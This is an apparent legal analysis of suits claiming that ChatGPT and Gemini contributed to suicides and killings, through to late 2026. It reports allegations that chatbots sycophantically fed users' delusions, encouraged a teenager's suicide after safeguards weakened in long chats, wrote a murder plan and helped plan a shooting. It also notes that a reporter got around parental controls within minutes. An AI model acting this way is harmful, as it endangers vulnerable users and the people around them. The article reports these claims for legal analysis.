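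The hotline referrals help OpenAI show that its safeguards worked some of the time. They do little to answer the failure-to-warn claims, since a hotline number does not warn anyone about ChatGPT. OpenAI had also already conceded that ChatGPT might first refer someone to a hotline but, after many messages, give an answer that violated its safeguards.

Jay Edelson, the family's lead lawyer, called the answer "disturbing" and said that OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the original complaint quoted "selective portions" of the chats. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal. By 17 December, the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

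Neither side appears to dispute that Adam discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months, that he had suicidal thoughts before then, or that ChatGPT sometimes referred him to sources of help. The wording of OpenAI's published rules is also a matter of record. It remains an allegation that OpenAI changed those rules to increase engagement, that Altman overruled safety staff, and that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

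### Suicide as a superseding cause

Even if the design was defective, OpenAI could argue that the suicide was a superseding cause, a later event that relieves it of liability for the death. The main California precedent is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a family alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated a man who then killed himself. The Court of Appeal said that a careless defendant is generally not liable if the person who died understood what he was doing and could have stopped himself, but may be liable if the negligence produced an uncontrollable impulse. A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress is liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide, even if he did not intend the death.

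This is one reason for the family to stress intent, but the amended complaint does not clearly meet the *Tate* standard. The family's lawyers allege that OpenAI intentionally relaxed its rules to keep users engaged, but deciding to run a risk is different from intending the harm, and they do not allege that OpenAI wanted to distress users.

The family can also distinguish *Tate*. The defendants there had allegedly caused a man's despair, whereas ChatGPT allegedly also supplied information and encouragement for the suicide itself. If the danger of suicide is what makes a design defective, it is odd to treat a suicide as an unforeseeable break in the chain of causation. This argument does not depend on intent, and it seems to deserve more weight than the label "intentional misconduct".

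Intent matters more clearly for punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff. California allows them if the plaintiff proves malice by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard of others' safety. The Raines seek punitive damages on Adam's claims but not on their own wrongful-death claim.

### Changes after the suit

When the family sued, OpenAI said it was developing tools to better detect emotional distress, according to Fortune (2025). Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI later announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT, and alerts for parents if the company determines that a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI also set up an expert council on well-being.

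Edelson PC calls OpenAI's announced measures cosmetic, noting that parents have to find the controls and switch them on, and that a Washington Post reporter got around them within minutes. The firm also alleges that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide, which seems to conflict with the alerts OpenAI announced. It adds that none of the council's eight members is an expert in suicide prevention. On 14 October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases".

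The changes could become evidence against OpenAI. California bars plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, but in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974) the state's Supreme Court held that the bar does not apply to strict liability. The Raines could therefore use the parental controls in their strict liability claims as proof that a safer design was feasible. They would still have to explain why measures they call ineffective would have protected Adam.

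## Coordinated cases, legal defences and rulings, November 2025 to December 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint and faced seven new suits in California state courts, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) describes all seven as product liability actions. Batt and Dinçer work for the Tech Justice Law Project, which represents the plaintiffs together with the Social Media Victims Law Center.

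Four of the suits concern people who died: Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joe Ceccanti (48). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes these ages from the plaintiffs' motion. Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin sued on their own behalf.

Lacey was the only minor among the seven, which makes most of these cases harder for plaintiffs than *Raine* in one respect. Age checks and parental controls are the safeguards that courts can most easily treat as product features, but they would not have protected an adult, so the adults' cases depend more on how ChatGPT talked to them.

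### Twelve cases before one judge

On 14 November, the lawyers asked the state to join the seven suits and *Raine* in a coordination proceeding (JCCP), the California procedure that puts similar cases from several counties before one judge. Each plaintiff keeps a separate claim and must still prove that ChatGPT caused the injury in that case. The petition, on file with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), attributes the harm in all eight cases to the same features: stored personal details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to keep talking, and availability at all hours. Constant availability is a weak candidate for a defect, since nearly every online service offers it.

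Like *Garcia*, four of the eight cases also claim negligence per se (breach of a safety statute). The petition cites California's laws on involuntary manslaughter and on aiding suicide. The aiding-suicide law covers only someone who "deliberately" aids or encourages a suicide, so the plaintiffs would presumably have to show a deliberate act by people at OpenAI, not just careless design.

OpenAI supported coordination, which the Raines and First County Bank, which is suing over a killing, opposed. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026 for twelve cases, the original eight and four later ones. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 after the hearing. The thirteenth may be *Knowlton*, which Murphy left out because he had no evidence of proper notice.

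Murphy paused all twelve cases until a coordination trial judge took over. Until then, nobody could file discovery motions or pursue challenges to the pleadings, but the parties still had to negotiate over unresolved discovery disputes. OpenAI had already scheduled its own motion for a stay, which Murphy's order made unnecessary. The Raines opposed the pause, probably because they had the oldest case and therefore the most to lose from a delay.

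The next reported step came six months later, in August, when Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four co-lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He warned them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay". Microsoft is now also a defendant. The Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* gives the number of coordinated cases as 19.

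In large coordinated cases, the plaintiffs often file a master complaint, which sets out their shared allegations once. One should not be hard to write here, because the claims have become fairly standard. Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June over the death of Alice Carrier, has the same seven causes of action as *Raine*. But by early December 2026 there was no public sign of a master complaint, a ruling on a demurrer or a trial date.

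Tech Justice Law and other firms filed four more cases in San Francisco on 14 October, and expect them to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause (Tech Justice Law, 2026). If they can prove this, OpenAI will have difficulty reusing its argument against the Raines about pre-existing risk. But Habib's father speaks of "a few conversations" over three months, which fits poorly with the theory that ChatGPT harms people by making them dependent on it.

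### Suits over harm to other people

Several plaintiffs now argue that a chatbot made its user dangerous to someone else. The table covers the main suits of this kind and two closely related ones, *Lyons* and *Gavalas*.

| Suit | Alleged harm | Orders so far |
|---|---|---|
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* (California state court) | A ChatGPT user killed his mother | Coordinated with the other state cases |
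| *Lyons v. OpenAI* (California federal court) | The same user's suicide | The case need not wait for the state one |
| *Doe v. OpenAI* (California state court) | Stalking | A temporary restraining order concerning an account |
| Florida State University suits (Florida federal court) | A mass shooting in April 2025 | No reported ruling on OpenAI's motions to dismiss |
| *Gavalas v. Google* | A Gemini user's delusions, violent plans and suicide | No reported ruling |

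The first two suits arose from the same events. On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut. Lawyers for both estates say that GPT-4o had for months confirmed his belief that people close to him were watching him and trying to kill him. First County Bank sued for Adams's estate. OpenAI cannot argue that Adams misused ChatGPT, and if she never used it, OpenAI cannot hold her to its user terms. Her estate also does not need to show that she bought or used the product, because California has let bystanders sue under strict liability since *Elmore v. American Motors Corp.* (1969).

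Soelberg's estate filed *Lyons* in federal court in December 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss or pause it under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court defer to a parallel state case in exceptional circumstances. Courthouse News reports that the two estates plead the same causes of action. Judge Richard Seeborg nevertheless refused on 13 April, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one. He pointed to failure to warn, which depends on the risks a company knew about. OpenAI may have known different things about suicide and about violence to others (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

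That reasoning could also hurt some plaintiffs. Evidence that OpenAI knew its safeguards against self-harm weakened in long conversations would help the Raines, but it wouldn't show that the company foresaw a murder.

In the April order, Seeborg decided only which court should hear the dispute. He gave no opinion on whether ChatGPT is a product or whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty. Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, lists the order as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which is accurate but easy to misread as a ruling on those questions. Judge William Orrick has since taken over the case, and the firm lists no later ruling.

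The plaintiff in *Doe* first claims negligent entrustment, then general negligence and the usual product claims (Edelson PC, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, 2026). Negligent entrustment means giving a dangerous thing to someone the defendant knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it; the standard example is lending a car to a drunk driver. The claim suits a stalking case because it concerns what OpenAI knew about one user, so the plaintiff need not show that ChatGPT is dangerous for everybody. OpenAI could answer that continuing to provide an online account is unlike handing over a car. The restraining order did not resolve this question, because such orders are emergency measures that keep the situation unchanged until a fuller hearing.

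Joel Gavalas sued Google on 4 March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, who was 36. He alleges that Gemini, Google's chatbot, sent Jonathan on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport before Jonathan killed himself (O'Brien, 2026). A Google spokesperson said that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. OpenAI also relies on hotline referrals in *Raine*, but they are a weaker defence against a claim about delusions, because a person who believes he is on a secret mission may not think he needs a hotline.

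### Is ChatGPT a product?

In its filings in the coordinated cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review. In Florida, the company asked a federal court to dismiss three shooting suits, arguing that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, "much less a defective one", as Law360 put it in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Earlier decisions give this argument some support. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a post from a University of Minnesota law journal, observes that courts have typically seen software as a service.

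The most helpful precedent for OpenAI is probably *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* ate mushrooms they had picked and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that strict liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. It also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts. But the judges distinguished aeronautical charts, which they considered technical tools, more like a compass. They suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be treated the same way.

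*Winter* fits some chatbot suits much better than others. It is closest to a case brought by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). As with the mushroom encyclopedia in *Winter*, the alleged harm came from bad information. Her parents could reply that a schedule made for one patient is closer to a tool than to a book, and that OpenAI built the system that wrote the schedule, whereas Putnam neither wrote nor edited the encyclopedia.

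The comparison is weaker for the claims about memory, sycophancy and age checks, since a book does not remember its readers or change its contents to please them. *Winter* also does not bind the California state courts, which decide questions of state law for themselves. It will carry more weight in *Lyons*, because a federal court within the Ninth Circuit is hearing that case.

Judges have already ruled on similar arguments about social media. In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected product liability claims against social media companies in a coordinated proceeding in Los Angeles but let negligence claims go ahead. A month later, in the federal litigation over the same platforms, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers considered whether each challenged function was more like a tangible product or more like an idea or expression. She allowed product claims over alleged defects such as weak age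 verification and missing parental controls.

If a judge applied the federal method to ChatGPT, the Raines' requests for age checks and alerts to parents would probably qualify. The memory feature is less certain, but the software stores details about a user regardless of what they are. Sycophancy would be the hardest to classify because OpenAI's training produced it, along with the rest of the model's behaviour, but users encounter it only as words. *Garcia* left the same problem open for characters' human mannerisms, and the adult plaintiffs in San Francisco cannot avoid it.

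Kuhl's ruling may be the better guide for the ChatGPT plaintiffs. They are in a California state court, their lawyers include social media specialists, and they have pleaded negligence alongside strict liability. They could also lose their product claims and still reach a jury. *KGM v. Meta*, which came out of Kuhl's proceeding, ended in a $6 million jury verdict against Meta and YouTube, including punitive damages, according to The Lanier Law Firm. Without the product claims, however, the ChatGPT plaintiffs would have to prove negligence and could not rely on the burden-shifting rule that makes California's risk-benefit test attractive.

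### Speech and Section 230

OpenAI's second defence is that the plaintiffs want to punish speech. It has apparently raised the First Amendment in the Florida shooting litigation, since a widow has told the court that the amendment does not protect the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

California courts have both accepted and rejected First Amendment defences in suits over deaths. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents sued over the suicide of their son, who had been listening to Ozzy Osbourne records. The Court of Appeal held that the First Amendment barred the suit because the songs did not intentionally incite an imminent suicide. But in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the state Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had sent teenagers racing across Los Angeles after a disc jockey. One of them forced another driver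 off the road and killed him. The court briefly rejected the First Amendment argument because the station was being sued for creating a foreseeable danger.

OpenAI can fairly argue that a chatbot's advice is more like a song lyric than a road race. The plaintiffs answer that Osbourne recorded the same song for everyone, whereas ChatGPT wrote its replies to one person, sometimes after he had described his plans to kill himself. That difference seems important because a rule against encouraging someone who has said he is suicidal would threaten far less speech than a rule against gloomy songs.

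The speech defence is strongest against claims that ChatGPT supplied true, publicly available facts, and weakest against claims about missing age checks. At least one Delaware court has also not given words written by AI a general exemption. In July 2026, Google failed to get a suit there dismissed in which the activist Robby Starbuck is suing over false statements from its AI, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported. That was a defamation case, however, and false statements that damage a reputation have long had less constitutional protection than most speech.

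AI companies may also invoke Section 230, which covers only content that others supply. In the federal social media cases, Gonzalez Rogers used it to bar claims over some features that distribute users' posts, such as recommendation algorithms, but let claims over age verification and parental controls proceed. A chatbot company has a weaker defence than a social media company because no outside user wrote the harmful text. OpenAI would have to argue that ChatGPT's replies to Soelberg came from its training data or from his own prompts.

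This would also be hard to reconcile with a claim that the replies are OpenAI's own protected expression. The company could avoid the contradiction by relying on its users' right to receive speech, as the court allowed Character Technologies to do in *Garcia*.

### The crimes of third parties

A person usually has no duty to stop someone else from committing a crime. In one of the Florida suits, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter was planning and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In its motion against three of the suits, OpenAI also argues that a chatbot's maker is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime.

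The usual reply is that the rule protects bystanders and that OpenAI helped create the danger. In California, *Weirum* supports this reply because it held the station liable for what its listeners did. In Florida, the plaintiffs can cite the foreseeable-risk rule Judge Conway applied in *Garcia*, but that case concerned a risk to the user himself. A judge could accept the rule and still find that a mass shooting was too remote, or that the gunman's decision was a superseding cause.

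The strength of OpenAI's defence depends largely on what ChatGPT allegedly contributed. OpenAI has a good defence if ChatGPT only gave the Florida gunman facts he could have found with a search engine, but the widow alleges that it helped him plan the attack. In the Connecticut case, the bank alleges that ChatGPT strengthened the delusion that gave Soelberg his motive. If so, the killing can hardly count as an independent event, and the argument about factual information has little to do with the case.

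A newer suit combines both theories. ChatGPT allegedly fed a North Carolina woman's delusions that her husband was abusive, then wrote her a "personalized plan" to murder him and get away with it (Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*). Such a plan would also be hard for OpenAI to describe as neutral information.

Even if OpenAI had a duty, the plaintiffs would have to identify a precaution that would have worked. A warning on Soelberg's screen might have meant nothing to a man who trusted ChatGPT more than his family, and his mother would not have seen it. Ending the conversations, or training the model to question his beliefs, seems more likely to have helped. The plaintiffs could also compare OpenAI to a therapist. Under *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), therapists in California must take reasonable steps to protect an identifiable victim of a patient's threats. But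 that duty comes from a professional relationship, and OpenAI will deny having one. Applying the duty to OpenAI would also require someone at the company to monitor private conversations, which many users would object to.

### Legislation and the state attorneys general

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame others. The law will probably change little in these cases, since OpenAI mainly blames users, their circumstances and third parties, but it could matter if the company argued that no human chose a particular reply. It would not stop OpenAI from arguing that the plaintiffs have failed to identify a design flaw.

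The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would have a much larger effect. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. OpenAI could no longer argue that ChatGPT is a service, at least for claims under the act. Plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect and show that it caused their injury.

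Following Florida's suit in June, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Those suits rest largely on consumer protection law, so the states could win without any court deciding that ChatGPT is a defective product.
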